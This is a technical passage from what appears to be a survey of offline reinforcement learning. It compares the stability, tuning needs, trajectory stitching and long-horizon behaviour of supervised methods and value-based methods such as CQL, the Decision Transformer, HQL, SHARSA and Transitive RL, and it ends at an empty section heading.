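With the original rewards, CQL was the steadiest of the three methods on the robot logs and the humanoid. When Bhargava and colleagues moved each episode's whole reward to its last step, CQL's average score halved and its spread grew about fifteenfold, while the Decision Transformer's results hardly changed. With this change, CQL scored 29.0 ± 19.6 on the walker's medium-replay log. Chen and colleagues had earlier made the same change to the hopper's medium-expert log, where CQL fell from 111 to 9 and the Decision Transformer stayed at 107.

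One explanation is that Bellman backups propagate rewards slowly, and return conditioning avoids these backups. But moving the reward to the end of the episode also makes it depend on everything that happened in the episode, which the current state does not record, so a critic given only the state can't predict it properly. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this and use the maze as a check, since its sparse reward depends only on the state. There CQL had a much smaller spread and a higher score than the Decision Transformer. Mazes also favor methods that can combine routes, which may explain the scores, but the small spread is still evidence against a general rule that sparse rewards make CQL erratic.

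Behaviour cloning is the purest supervised method in the table and has one of the widest spreads. Its training loss probably fell smoothly in every run, but a stable loss doesn't guarantee similar agents. A small difference in how two networks copy an action can decide whether a walking robot stays upright, and a policy cloned from a log with several levels of skill can mix several behaviours.

The clearest evidence that supervised methods are more stable comes from human demonstrations with the robot arm. On the simplest task, lifting a cube, with demonstrators of mixed skill, the Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning succeeded in every trial. CQL succeeded 56.7% of the time with a standard deviation of 40.3, so some of its five runs must have learned the task well and others hardly at all. Across three arm tasks, cloning did best at every level of demonstrator skill. As the average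 demonstration length rose from 105 to 269 steps, success fell from 91% to 60% for cloning, from 83% to 52% for the Decision Transformer, and from 46% to 6% for CQL. The longer demonstrations also came from less skilled people, so lower skill may have contributed to the drop. The ranking was similar across tasks. With skilled demonstrators, success fell from 100% on lifting to 29% on the longest task for cloning, from 100% to 1% for the Decision Transformer, and from 93% to 0% for CQL.

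Bhargava and colleagues also sorted the robot logs by return and trained on increasing shares of the best episodes. On the medium-replay logs, CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding more episodes, which were worse because of the sorting, sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the Decision Transformer's. The Decision Transformer's stability is useful in practice because a developer can add data without first checking that it will help.

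Some of the volatility reported in the comparison is variation between tasks rather than instability across seeds. When Bhargava and colleagues doubled the logs by adding random behaviour, CQL and the Decision Transformer each lost less than 10% on average. But with skilled human demonstrations, CQL lost almost all its success on the lifting task and nearly doubled its success on a can-moving task. This variation would make CQL hard to recommend for a new task even if its results on each task were consistent across seeds.

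They tested the effect of randomness on finished agents by adding noise to the actions of policies trained on deterministic data. With moderate noise and the medium-expert logs, all three methods lost about the same share of their scores. With stronger noise and the medium-replay logs, CQL held up better than the other two. Because the noise was added after training, the test doesn't cover the problem of lucky episodes in the log or measure how steadily the methods train.

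### Settings that supervised methods depend on

If supervised methods are easier to train, they should also need less tuning. Emmons and colleagues give the best evidence on this for return conditioning, and it is mixed. They varied the width of RvS's network and the amount of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. Wider networks did better on the hopper and on human demonstrations in the kitchen. Dropout usually helped in the kitchen, made no difference when an arm pushed an object, and hurt on the hopper and in a medium-sized ant maze. No single setting suited all four tasks. Prediction error on held-out data is also an unreliable guide to choosing settings. In the kitchen, it was nearly identical for configurations whose returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

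Performance can depend even more on what the network conditions on. In the kitchen, RvS averaged 1.0 when Emmons and colleagues conditioned it on returns and 54.0 when they conditioned it on the goal state with all the subtasks finished. Specifying that goal state requires knowing what the reward is for, which can't be determined from the reward alone. Filtering can fail just as badly. On the small log of complete kitchen demonstrations, plain cloning scored 65, but cloning the top 10% scored 4, presumably because so few examples remained.

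The Decision Transformer also has a setting to tune, the length of the history it takes as input. Chen and colleagues found that cutting this from 30 steps to one lowered its *Breakout* score from 268 to 74, and cutting it from 50 to one lowered its *Pong* score from 106 to 2.5. On the robot logs, Bhargava and colleagues found no benefit from more than one step. A developer would have to test whether a longer history helps on a given task.

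Performance is also sensitive to the requested return, which is chosen after training. Emmons and colleagues trained RvS on the walker's medium-expert log and varied the request. Requesting 100 gave a return of about 70, while requesting 110 gave about 105. The log has two clusters of episodes, and the policy reproduced one or the other but nothing in between. Chen and colleagues found that returns matched requests almost perfectly on the walker, but they used the medium-replay log, which records an agent's whole progress and so probably has fewer gaps. How finely an operator can control such an agent therefore seems to depend on the spread of returns in the log as well as on the method.

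### Forecasting value-based training from small runs

Value-based learning has a reputation for unpredictable training, unlike supervised learning. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) tested this reputation of value-based learning in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, using 12 simulated control tasks with 5 to 10 random seeds per task. They used Soft Actor-Critic, a version of it with larger and more heavily regularised networks (BRO), and an algorithm designed for many parallel simulators (PQL).

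The quantity they vary is the updates-to-data ratio, σ, which is the number of training updates for each new step of experience. A higher ratio extracts more from the same data but costs more computation and increases the risk of overfitting. Their method has three stages:

1. Run small experiments to find the best batch size and learning rate at several ratios. Both turn out to fall as a power of σ.
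2. Use those settings to measure how much data the agent needs to reach a given score at each ratio.
3. Fit a curve to the results and extend it to ratios or budgets that the fit did not include.

The curve for the data requirement is

D(σ) = D_min + (β / σ)^α

where D_min is the amount of data that no number of extra updates can replace. For four standard robot tasks, the fit gives D(σ) = D_min · [1 + (4.02 / σ)^0.69]. One update per step therefore requires about 3.6 times D_min, and eight updates per step about 1.6 times. The developer saves 55% of the data but performs 3.6 times as many updates in total. Rybkin and colleagues held out the largest budgets or the most extreme ratios, and report that their fits predicted them reliably.

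Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added the size of the network, N, to the formula:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

Over four harder tasks, the average error in predicted data requirements was 10.0% for the combinations of σ and N used in the fit, 14.9% for combinations between them and 18.0% for combinations beyond them. The predictions are accurate enough to plan a budget. At the same computing budget, scaling only the network needed 11% more data on average than choosing both σ and N by the formula, and scaling only the number of updates needed 26% more.

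The forecasts work partly because they correct for a problem caused by bootstrapping. Fu and colleagues found that large batches made small critics fit their training targets better but predict held-out transitions worse, which they call TD-overfitting. Large critics could use large batches without this problem. To find the cause, they trained a second critic on the first critic's targets, without letting it influence those targets. When the first critic was small, the second predicted held-out transitions poorly even if it was much larger. The problem therefore came mainly from the poor targets that a small critic produces, and less from its limited capacity to fit them.

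The best batch size at eight updates per step varied about fortyfold across network sizes, so a setting that works in a small run can be wrong for a large one. Moderate errors in batch size had a fairly small effect. A batch between half and two thirds of the recommended size raised the data requirement by 22%, and one between an eighth and a sixteenth of that size raised it by 52%.

Predictable scaling also depends on the design of the critic. Farebrother and colleagues note that enlarging a value network can lower its performance. In their experiments on variants of the game *Asteroids*, a critic trained with the classification loss described earlier improved more reliably with size than one trained with squared error. The algorithms that Fu and colleagues studied also use networks designed for stable scaling, so their forecasts don't apply to every critic.

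These forecasts also provide little evidence about collapse. Rybkin and colleagues average the returns over seeds, then replace the result with the closest sequence that never decreases. If the average returns at four checkpoints were 300, 700, 200 and 650, they would become 300, 450, 450 and 650, which hides the fall to 200. This is reasonable for estimating how much data an agent needs to reach a target for the first time. But an algorithm whose data needs are easy to forecast could still lose its performance later, or fail completely on one seed in ten.

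Both studies cover agents that collect their own data, and Rybkin and colleagues leave fixed logs to future work. Neither includes a supervised method, so we can't tell from them which family is easier to forecast. The supervised results above are not especially regular either. Bhargava and colleagues found that in Atari, the Decision Transformer improved with more data up to 1.5 million steps, but that adding layers made little difference or hurt performance.

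### Steadier training or better scores?

None of these comparisons reports the number of diverging runs for both families, and the counts reported earlier come from value-based algorithms without a supervised control. Small samples can't show that divergence is rare, since five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. The belief that supervised training rarely diverges therefore rests mostly on the argument from fixed targets, which is strong but applies only to the loss.

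Whether supervised methods vary less across seeds depends on the data. The Decision Transformer was much steadier than CQL on human demonstrations of arm tasks and when all the reward came at the end. CQL was as steady or steadier on large logs with frequent rewards, and behaviour cloning often varied more than either. A developer with a narrow log or late rewards can reasonably expect more failed runs from a bootstrapped critic, and should probably try a supervised method first. The experiments give little reason to expect supervised training to be steadier when the data is broad, rewards are frequent and the critic is well regularised, and both kinds of method still need tuning.

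## Can supervised methods combine parts of different experiences?

Every supervised method so far learns from logged actions, so its hardest case is a task that no logged episode completes. Suppose the delivery robot works in a second building, where the dock opens directly onto the lobby, and its log comes from two programs. One sent the robot from the dock through the lobby to a storeroom fifty times, and the other sent it from the front entrance through the lobby to the mailroom fifty times. Each move again earns −1, except the move into the mailroom, which earns +10, so trips from the dock returned −2 and trips from the entrance returned 9. No trip went from the dock to the mailroom, but the log contains both moves of that route, which would return 9. Finding the route requires stitching together parts of different trips.

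### How value passes through the lobby

Q-learning updates one move at a time and ignores which trip the move came from. It learns from the entrance trips that moving from the lobby to the mailroom is worth 10. Its backup for the move from the dock to the lobby then uses that 10, although no trip from the dock ever earned it. Other ways of estimating the same move's value give very different answers:

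| Estimate for the move from the dock to the lobby | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo average | average return of the trips that made this move | −2 |
| Bootstrapping from the average logged move in the lobby | −1 + (10 − 1)/2 | 3.5 |
| Bootstrapping from the best logged move in the lobby | −1 + 10 | 9 |

Bootstrapping combines the trips even without a maximum, because the lobby's value comes from all the trips that passed through it. The Monte Carlo estimate uses only what followed on the same trip.

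A return-conditioned policy has the same limitation as the Monte Carlo estimate. Every logged move from the dock has the label −2, so the log has no example of a request for 9 there. A request for −2 becomes −1 in the lobby and leads to the storeroom. Requesting 9 might still work by luck. If the network responds to the unfamiliar request by copying the logged moves from the dock, the robot goes to the lobby, where the request becomes 10. In the log, that request always went with a move to the mailroom.

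If a single policy had chosen each move based only on the current room, a large enough log would include some trips from the dock to the mailroom. So such gaps arise when several policies produced the log, or when the log is small compared with the number of possible routes.

### A case that more data do not solve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small counterexample in which even unlimited data do not help. The equivalent in the robot's building is to add fifty trips from the dock that go to a garage, make one more move and stop. Every trip from the dock still returns −2, but a robot that copies the log now goes to the lobby only half the time.

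A request for 9 at the dock remains undefined. A request for −2 there sends the robot to the lobby half the time. If the robot then updates its request in the usual way, it goes on to the storeroom, so it never reaches the mailroom. The operator could make inconsistent requests, −2 at the dock and 10 in the lobby, but the robot would still succeed only half the time. Adding a million trips in the same proportions would not change these frequencies. A Bellman backup can find the best route from the existing log.

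The Decision Transformer can do even worse because its input includes the earlier part of the trip. No logged trip from the dock ended in the mailroom, so the training data never combined a start at the dock with a request for 10 in the lobby.

A neural network might generalise beyond these frequencies, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested networks on their moving-point task with a wall added. In an easy version, some logged episodes went upwards from the starting region, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, the plain return-conditioned network, did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept reproducing the whole upward route.

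A harder version added episodes that moved rightward from the starting region, like the robot's trips to the garage. RvS then did no better than cloning the best episodes, because falling back on the behaviour policy no longer reliably led it towards the goal. TD3+BC, which is value-based, also performed poorly, perhaps because its cloning term led it to imitate the added episodes.

### Stitching as generalisation

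A supervised policy can take a goal as input instead of a return. Training then labels each logged action with a place the robot reached later on the same trip. In the robot's log, examples that start at the dock have the lobby, the storeroom or the garage as their goal, and examples that start at the entrance have the lobby or the mailroom. No example starts at the dock and has the mailroom as its goal, although both places appear in the log.

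*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, 2024) describes stitching as generalisation to unseen pairs of state and goal. More trajectories of the same kinds leave the same pairs missing, so larger datasets and models need not help. The supervised methods failed on datasets that Ghugare built to test for stitching.

The proposed remedy is to add the missing pairs to the training data. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, describe the procedure, which works as follows on the robot's log:

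1. Take a logged move and a goal reached later on the same trip, such as the move from the dock with the lobby as its goal.
2. Find a similar state on another trip by grouping nearby states into clusters. Here this is the lobby on a trip from the entrance.
3. Choose a state that came later on that other trip, such as the mailroom, and make it the new goal.
4. Train the policy to make the original move when given the new goal.

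This relabeling teaches the robot to go from the dock to the lobby when its goal is the mailroom. It requires no bootstrapping because the new label is a logged state, not a value estimate. Ghugare found that supervised methods could then complete tasks whose start and goal never occurred together in the log.

The remedy depends on finding states that are actually connected. In one maze, Lei and colleagues found that a Decision Transformer trained this way often produced routes that crossed walls, which they attribute to goals outside the data. Clustering by distance might also contribute, since it can group places on opposite sides of a thin wall. In two mazes that the agent saw as images, a cruder method that takes new goals at random from other episodes did worse than no augmentation.

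### Monte Carlo critics that stitch

Networks may also make some of these connections without new labels. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this by training critics with TD and Monte Carlo targets. They point out that two episodes rarely pass through exactly the same state, except in small or highly constrained problems. When episodes don't share states, even TD learning depends on the network giving similar states similar values.

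Stitching, or combining parts of different experiences, can be exact or generalised. In exact stitching, the data contain a route from the start to some waypoint and another from that waypoint to the goal. In generalised stitching, the two routes share no waypoint, so the network has to bridge the gap between them.

Their agents carry boxes to target squares on a grid. The task resembles the puzzle game Sokoban, but there are no walls and the agent lifts boxes instead of pushing them, so it can't get stuck. The number of arrangements grows quickly, from 560 for three boxes on a 4×4 grid to over a million for eight boxes on a 5×5 grid. The grid supports two tests:

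- Quarters tests exact stitching. In training, the agent moves all the boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring one. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do in two familiar stages.
- Few-to-Many tests generalised stitching. In training, some boxes already stand on their targets. In the test, none do, so the agent has to move more boxes than it ever did in training.

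They trained both deep Q-networks (DQN) and C-learning with each kind of target. C-learning trains a classifier to recognise states that really came later in an episode. They also used contrastive reinforcement learning, a related method with Monte Carlo targets. Each agent collected 500 million steps of its own experience, and most results cover five seeds.

In Quarters with one box, DQN with TD targets was nearly perfect in both training and testing, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse in testing than in training. But with four boxes, even the TD agent's test success fell to 0%. A typical failure began when the agent carried one box towards the diagonal quarter too early, which produced an arrangement it had never seen in training.

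In Few-to-Many, Monte Carlo methods also stitched. The contrastive method still did well with four boxes after training that required moving only three. When agents trained to move two boxes had to move three, the gap between training and test success was relatively small for every method except DQN with Monte Carlo targets, which probably explored too little. DQN with TD targets had almost no gap.

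Larger critics narrowed the gap for both kinds of target. Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced a network of two layers of 256 units with one of eight layers of 1,024 units, and concluded that size mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. However, they tested size only in Few-to-Many, so it is unclear whether a large Monte Carlo critic could also succeed in Quarters. Every test state in Few-to-Many had occurred in training, so generalised stitching may not be the harder problem here, despite its name. Once the agent places one extra box, the rest of the task is also of a familiar kind, whereas in Quarters it has to move every box before that happens.

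They also tried building stitching into the critic's design by using a quasimetric network. Such a network satisfies the triangle inequality, so its estimated distance from A to C can't exceed its estimated distance from A to B plus that from B to C. This lowered success, perhaps because the design also allows for routes that are longer in one direction than in the other, and this grid has none.

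These results do not directly apply to return conditioning on a fixed log. The agents collected new experience throughout training, so they could test their estimates and learn from the results. They also chose actions by comparing Q-values, which a return-conditioned policy does not learn. The experiments still show that stitching does not always require bootstrapping, and that a good score on a stitching test may depend as much on the network as on the learning rule.

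### Putting a critic's values into the labels

Another way to give a supervised policy stitching is to correct the label that misled it. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first train CQL, the pessimistic critic, on the log. They then work backwards through each episode and replace the return-to-go R with

R(t − 1) = r(t − 1) + max[ R(t), V(s_t) ]

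where V is the critic's estimate. If the critic correctly values the lobby at 10, the label for moving there from the dock rises from −2 to 9, while the label for the garage stays at −2. The Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels in the usual way, and a request for 9 at the dock leads to the lobby.

Bootstrapping has returned through the labels. The policy's loss still has fixed targets, but its inputs now depend on a critic trained by Bellman backups. The results show both the benefit and the risk:

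| Task | CQL | Decision Transformer | Relabelled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 40.0 | 15.9 | 42.2 |
| Average over six walled mazes | 71.0 | 17.0 | 43.8 |
| Hopper, medium log, all reward at the end | 23.4 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay log, all reward at the end | 3.5 | 64.6 | 30.3 |

On the grid, each move deducted 10 points and reaching the goal added 100, so the best possible return was 50. The log held 100 episodes of random moves, none with a return above −10. Even the ordinary Decision Transformer scored higher than any of these episodes, but relabelling brought it much closer to 50. These scores are the best from each training run. By the end of training, both transformers had fallen further below their best scores than CQL had, which Yamagata and colleagues attribute to overfitting and unstable learning.

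The hopper results show that a poor critic does not always do harm, because when its values are too low, taking the maximum keeps the observed returns. But taking the maximum also keeps overestimates, and on the walker CQL's values were too high in most states. Making CQL much more pessimistic raised the relabelled version's score from 30.3 to 46.9, still well below the score with the original labels.

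*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues) replaces returns with advantages. It trains value networks with TD targets, labels each logged action with its estimated advantage, and trains a transformer to predict the action from the recent history and this label. Another network predicts the highest advantage available in each state, and the transformer receives this prediction as its label at run time. With correct values for the best logged moves, the move from the dock to the lobby has an advantage of −1 + 10 − 9 = 0, and the move to the garage has an advantage of −11. The transformer can therefore distinguish the two moves, although both led to the same return.

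This design explicitly uses bootstrapping, and a setting controls how much. On standard robot logs, Gao and colleagues estimated advantages from a single step of reward and the next state's value. ACT scored higher than the other sequence models they compared on eight of the nine logs, though these tasks test stitching less directly than mazes do. In *2048*, ACT learned to make the 128 tile every time despite the game's randomness, while the Decision Transformer settled on a worse policy.

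When all the reward came at the end, Gao and colleagues switched to advantages based on the whole observed return. ACT then averaged 81.7 over four logs, compared with 88.0 for the Decision Transformer and 62.7 for IQL. With these advantages, the label is the observed return minus a baseline, so it no longer passes value from one trip to another. The designer has to choose between combining parts of different trips and avoiding a critic that learns poorly from late rewards.

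### Asking for the best return in the data

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, keep the original labels and change the requested return. Their method, R2CSL, estimates the highest logged return from each state and requests it there, instead of subtracting past rewards from an initial target. In the robot's building without the garage trips, it requests −2 at the dock and 10 in the lobby, and the robot reaches the mailroom. R2CSL doesn't bootstrap, because its estimate comes from observed returns.

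Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal version does at least as well as any ordinary return-conditioned policy whose requested returns appear in the data. The proof relies on a result for deterministic environments. They acknowledge that in random environments, a policy that requests the highest return ever observed may repeat risky actions that succeeded by luck.

The guarantee does not cover finding the best route either. Once the log includes the garage trips, both moves from the dock have a best return of −2, so R2CSL picks the lobby only half the time. It automatically makes the inconsistent requests from the counterexample and has the same 50% limit.

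The highest return must also be estimated carefully. The expectile from IQL gives a value between the observed returns. In the lobby, a setting of 0.95 gives 9.45, which no trip achieved. Liu and colleagues therefore also use quantiles, which can recover the highest return of 10 exactly. In a simple maze, a setting of 0.95 was enough when 10% of the logged episodes reached the goal, but 0.99 was needed when 1% did.

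To remove the 50% limit, Liu and colleagues propose relabelling the log repeatedly. Each pass labels a move with its reward plus the best labelled return from the next state, so the move from the dock to the lobby gets −1 + 10 = 9. In a deterministic environment with episodes of H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that the data cover. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses returns already available from the previous one. But from the second pass on, the labels depend on earlier labels that combine different episodes, much as in a Bellman backup, so the method effectively bootstraps. Their experiments suggest that bootstrapping matters, since versions without dynamic programming scored below 4 out of 100 in medium-sized ant mazes, and adding a Q-function learned by dynamic programming raised this to about 50.

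Q-conditioned maximisation, a method from Lei and colleagues, uses no bootstrapping. It first trains a model to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a given goal under the behaviour policy. This probability, discounted for delay, is a Q-value if reaching the goal is the only reward. The policy then takes this value as an extra input, and at run time it receives the highest value the data support for the current state and goal.

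Lei and colleagues illustrate the method with an example much like the robot's. Combining trips at the lobby would give going there a probability of 1/2 of leading to the mailroom, and going to the garage 0, so the policy would choose the lobby. But their model trains only on goals from later in the same episode, and no trip from the dock reached the mailroom. A perfect fit to those examples would give 0 for both moves, just as the Monte Carlo average gave −2. In practice, the network therefore has to produce the 1/2 by generalising.

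Networks seem able to combine parts of different experiences to a useful extent. The method outperformed Ghugare's augmentation in most of the mazes, and a version for returns scored 316 out of 600 in the ant mazes, compared with 126 for the Decision Transformer and 432 for IQL. The method fell short of the best value-based scores, however. Its training also fluctuated widely in the medium and large point mazes, so avoiding bootstrapping did not guarantee stability here.

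## What does a long horizon do to each method?

So far, "long-horizon" has meant either remembering a distant cause or assembling a plan that no logged episode contains. Assembling a plan can be hard even when the plan is short. The robot's route from the dock to the mailroom takes only two moves, and return conditioning still missed it. Length creates separate problems, since even an agent that already has a good plan may need to execute thousands of steps without a serious mistake. Both families of methods get worse as tasks get longer, but for different reasons.

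### How a critic's errors add up

A critic can have a low training loss and still be badly wrong about the start of an episode. Xu and colleagues show why with a short derivation. Suppose a fixed policy passes through a deterministic task of H steps without discounting, and the critic has the exact value at the end. Write Q_t for the critic's estimate at step t and T_t for the true value. Then define

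one-step error: e_t = Q_t − r_t − Q_{t+1}

value error: ε_t = Q_t − T_t

The true values satisfy T_t = r_t + T_{t+1}, so subtracting gives e_t = ε_t − ε_{t+1}. Adding these differences from step t to the end leaves

ε_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_{H−1}

The value error is exactly the sum of all the later one-step errors. TD training only measures the one-step errors, because its loss is the average of e². A loss of 0.01 means a typical one-step error of 0.1, and the resulting value error depends on how these errors combine:

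| Steps to the end | Independent errors | Equal errors with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 6.3 | 400 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. Errors with the same sign don't cancel, so their sum can grow in proportion to the number of steps. This happens if, for example, every reward is negative and the network shrinks all its estimates slightly towards zero. Neither growth rate is inevitable, because errors that alternate in sign can cancel almost completely, and a fully converged table of values has no one-step errors to add up.

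The agent uses the critic to compare actions, so an error of 6.3 can matter even when the true value is −4,000. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and two actions lead along separate routes, one five steps longer than the other. If the two estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 6.3, the critic would rate the longer route higher about 29% of the time.

Discounting limits how much errors accumulate, but it also shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.995, independent one-step errors of 0.1 add up to a typical error of at most about 1, however long the task is. But a reward of 1 that is 4,000 steps away is worth only about 0.000000002 at the start, far too little for the critic to detect. A discount of 0.9999 keeps 67% of that reward's value but hardly limits the errors over 4,000 steps.

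### The combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors accumulate this way on a task simple enough that its true values are known. The task, called a combination lock, is a line of H states with two actions each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. The data covered every state and action evenly, so the networks never had to estimate values for actions missing from the data.

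One experiment compared two deep Q-networks, one bootstrapping after a single step and the other after 64 steps, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. In the longest lock, value has to pass through 4,096 backups with one-step bootstrapping and only 64 with 64-step bootstrapping. The two networks had similar TD errors, but the one-step network's value estimates were much further from the true values, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew. Its estimates were less accurate in states further from the end, as the derivation predicts. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

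Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified lock. As its length rose from 512 to 4,096 states, the one-step critic's error grew about a thousandfold. If the one-step errors had stayed the same size, their total would have grown only 2.8 times if they were independent, or 8 times if they all had the same sign. So the one-step errors must have grown as well, perhaps because a million updates were too few to carry accurate values all the way back.

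### Why longer backups are not a complete answer

Bootstrapping after n steps means fewer backups, but the target then includes whatever the logged policy did during those steps. If it made a mistake, the target counts the cost of the mistake against the action that came before it. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the error at the start of the task:

(typical error)² ≈ (H / n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · Ā²

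L is the TD loss and Ā is the average advantage of the logged actions that the targets pass through, which is zero if they are all optimal and negative otherwise. The first term shrinks as n grows and the second one increases. For H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, the formula gives these errors:

| Quality of the logged actions | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All optimal | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
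| One in 1,000 wastes a reward of 1 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| One in 100 wastes a reward of 1 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

One-step targets are the best of the three once 1% of the log is mistakes. This matches the experiments on the modified lock, where 64-step learning was accurate with clean data but much less accurate once 12% of the logged segments contained a wrong action.

Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, chooses the length of each target separately:

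Y_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) + γ c_{t+1} · [ Y_{t+1} − Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ]

To set the gate c, the algorithm samples a few actions from a cloned policy. If the logged action's Q-value is at least as high as every sample's, c is 1 and the target continues along the logged episode. Otherwise c is 0, and the target stops there and uses the critic's estimate.

In the delivery robot's first building, a trip through the courtyard returned 6, so an ordinary multi-step target for the first move would be 6. If the critic already values turning left in the corridor at 9 and turning right at 7, HQL's gate closes at the right turn and the target becomes −1 + 9 = 8, the return of the best route. On a trip through the lobby, the gate stays open and the target includes the observed rewards.

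When the data contained mistakes, HQL had the lowest error on the lock at every length. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, lasting 500 to 4,000 steps, its success rate averaged 74%, compared with 49% for the best ordinary TD method, which used 8-step targets. The gain did not come from long targets, since 77% of HQL's logged targets covered a single step and none covered more than six.

HQL also improved agents that used other policy extraction methods. With one of these methods, using HQL's critic raised success at moving three cubes from 1% to 80%. Extraction often mattered more than the critic in the comparisons described earlier, but on this longer task the critic clearly limited the agent's performance.

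These scores come after a million steps of new experience. After training on the log alone, HQL averaged 40%, with 1% in the largest ant maze and 10% in the largest humanoid maze. The gate also depends on the critic's ranking of actions, so if the critic ranks them wrongly, the gate will keep the wrong segments.

### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues tested whether more data would solve these problems by generating up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. One task is to rearrange eight cubes with a robot arm. Two are versions of the puzzle *Lights Out*, in which the arm has to press buttons in the right combination. The last is to walk a humanoid robot with 21 degrees of freedom through a giant maze, which can take thousands of steps.

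The experiments removed other possible causes of failure. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images, and the goals stayed within the range of the data. The standard algorithms could solve smaller versions of the same tasks using data from the same scripts.

Park and colleagues tested four methods: behaviour cloning with a flow-matching policy, IQL, an actor-critic with a cloning term (SAC+BC), and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which learns its critic without TD backups. Every method failed completely on one of the four tasks, the one with cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. They then enlarged SAC+BC's networks up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters. This helped on some tasks, but performance still levelled off or even fell, and the largest model took eight days to train. They acknowledge that an even larger network with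 a lower learning rate might do better.

Shortening the horizon helped more, even with the original small networks. Park and colleagues distinguish the value horizon, the number of backups between a reward and an early decision, from the policy horizon, how far ahead the policy's goal lies. Multi-step targets shorten the value horizon, and adding them to SAC+BC improved its performance on many tasks. A hierarchy shortens the policy horizon because one network picks a nearby subgoal and another only has to reach it. Adding a hierarchy to plain behavioral cloning also produced large gains, but on different tasks. On the cube task, agents without a hierarchy struggled to score above zero.

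Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. At each step it works as follows:

1. A cloned high-level policy proposes several subgoals, each a state that the agent might reach n steps later.
2. A critic scores the proposals, and the agent adopts the best one.
3. A cloned low-level policy chooses an action that leads towards that subgoal.

The critic backs up values n steps at a time, so with subgoals 50 steps apart, a 4,000-step task would need 80 backups. Like the one-step methods described earlier, the critic evaluates the logged behaviour. Both of the method's policies are trained by supervised learning. This method and a variant that also scores individual actions were the only approaches to make real progress on all four tasks.

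SHARSA did not master all of these very long tasks, and more data did not always improve it. It also relies on the logged behaviour being nearly optimal over short stretches, the same assumption that causes trouble for multi-step targets. Still, the best results on these tasks came from combining cloned policies with a little bootstrapping, which suggests that long horizons don't simply favour value-based methods.

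### Splitting the route in half

An n-step target divides the number of backups by n, so it still grows in proportion to the horizon. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, reduce it further for tasks in which the agent only has to reach a goal as fast as possible. Let d(s, g) be the smallest number of steps from s to g. In a deterministic environment, these distances obey the triangle inequality for any intermediate state w:

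d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

with equality if w lies on a shortest route. If the value of a goal d steps away is γ^d, adding distances means multiplying values, which gives the update

V(s, g) ← the largest V(s, w) · V(w, g) over all intermediate states w

Two accurate 50-step estimates can be combined into a 100-step estimate, two of those into a 200-step estimate, and so on. With perfectly chosen midpoints, about 12 rounds of doubling cover 4,096 steps, while one-step TD would need 4,096 rounds of updates.

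Taking the maximum over all states would bring back Q-learning's overestimation. Transitive RL therefore only uses midpoints from the same logged episode and replaces the maximum with an expectile. It performed substantially worse with random midpoints from outside the episode. With this restriction, however, stitching between episodes depends on how well the network generalises.

The paper compared methods on three of the four tasks above, leaving out the cubes, with the billion-transition datasets and four seeds. The figures are success rates in per cent:

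| Method | Humanoid maze | 4×5 puzzle | 4×6 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IQL | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| SAC+BC | 5 | 19 | 11 |
| One-step TD | 3 | 19 | 13 |
| CRL | 62 | 1 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo critic | 79 | 47 | 37 |
| Transitive RL | 79 | 97 | 51 |

IQL scored 20% on the smaller puzzle because it always reached one goal and never reached the other four. On the larger puzzle, no method ever reached the hardest of the five goals.

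The Monte Carlo critic uses ordinary regression, without bootstrapping, to predict how many steps separate two states in the same episode, and it beat one-step TD on all three tasks. So the advantage over cloning on these tasks comes from using a value function to choose actions, and one-step bootstrapping makes that value function worse. TD with a carefully chosen number of steps matched Transitive RL, but the best number differed between tasks.

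Avoiding bootstrapping did not guarantee steady results either. CRL averaged 62% in the maze with a standard deviation of 42 points across seeds, so some runs must have done very well and others very poorly. The Monte Carlo critic's standard deviation was only 4 points.

Transitive RL itself doesn't yet apply to random environments or to tasks with general rewards, and it is unclear whether it can.

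### Mistakes in a copied policy

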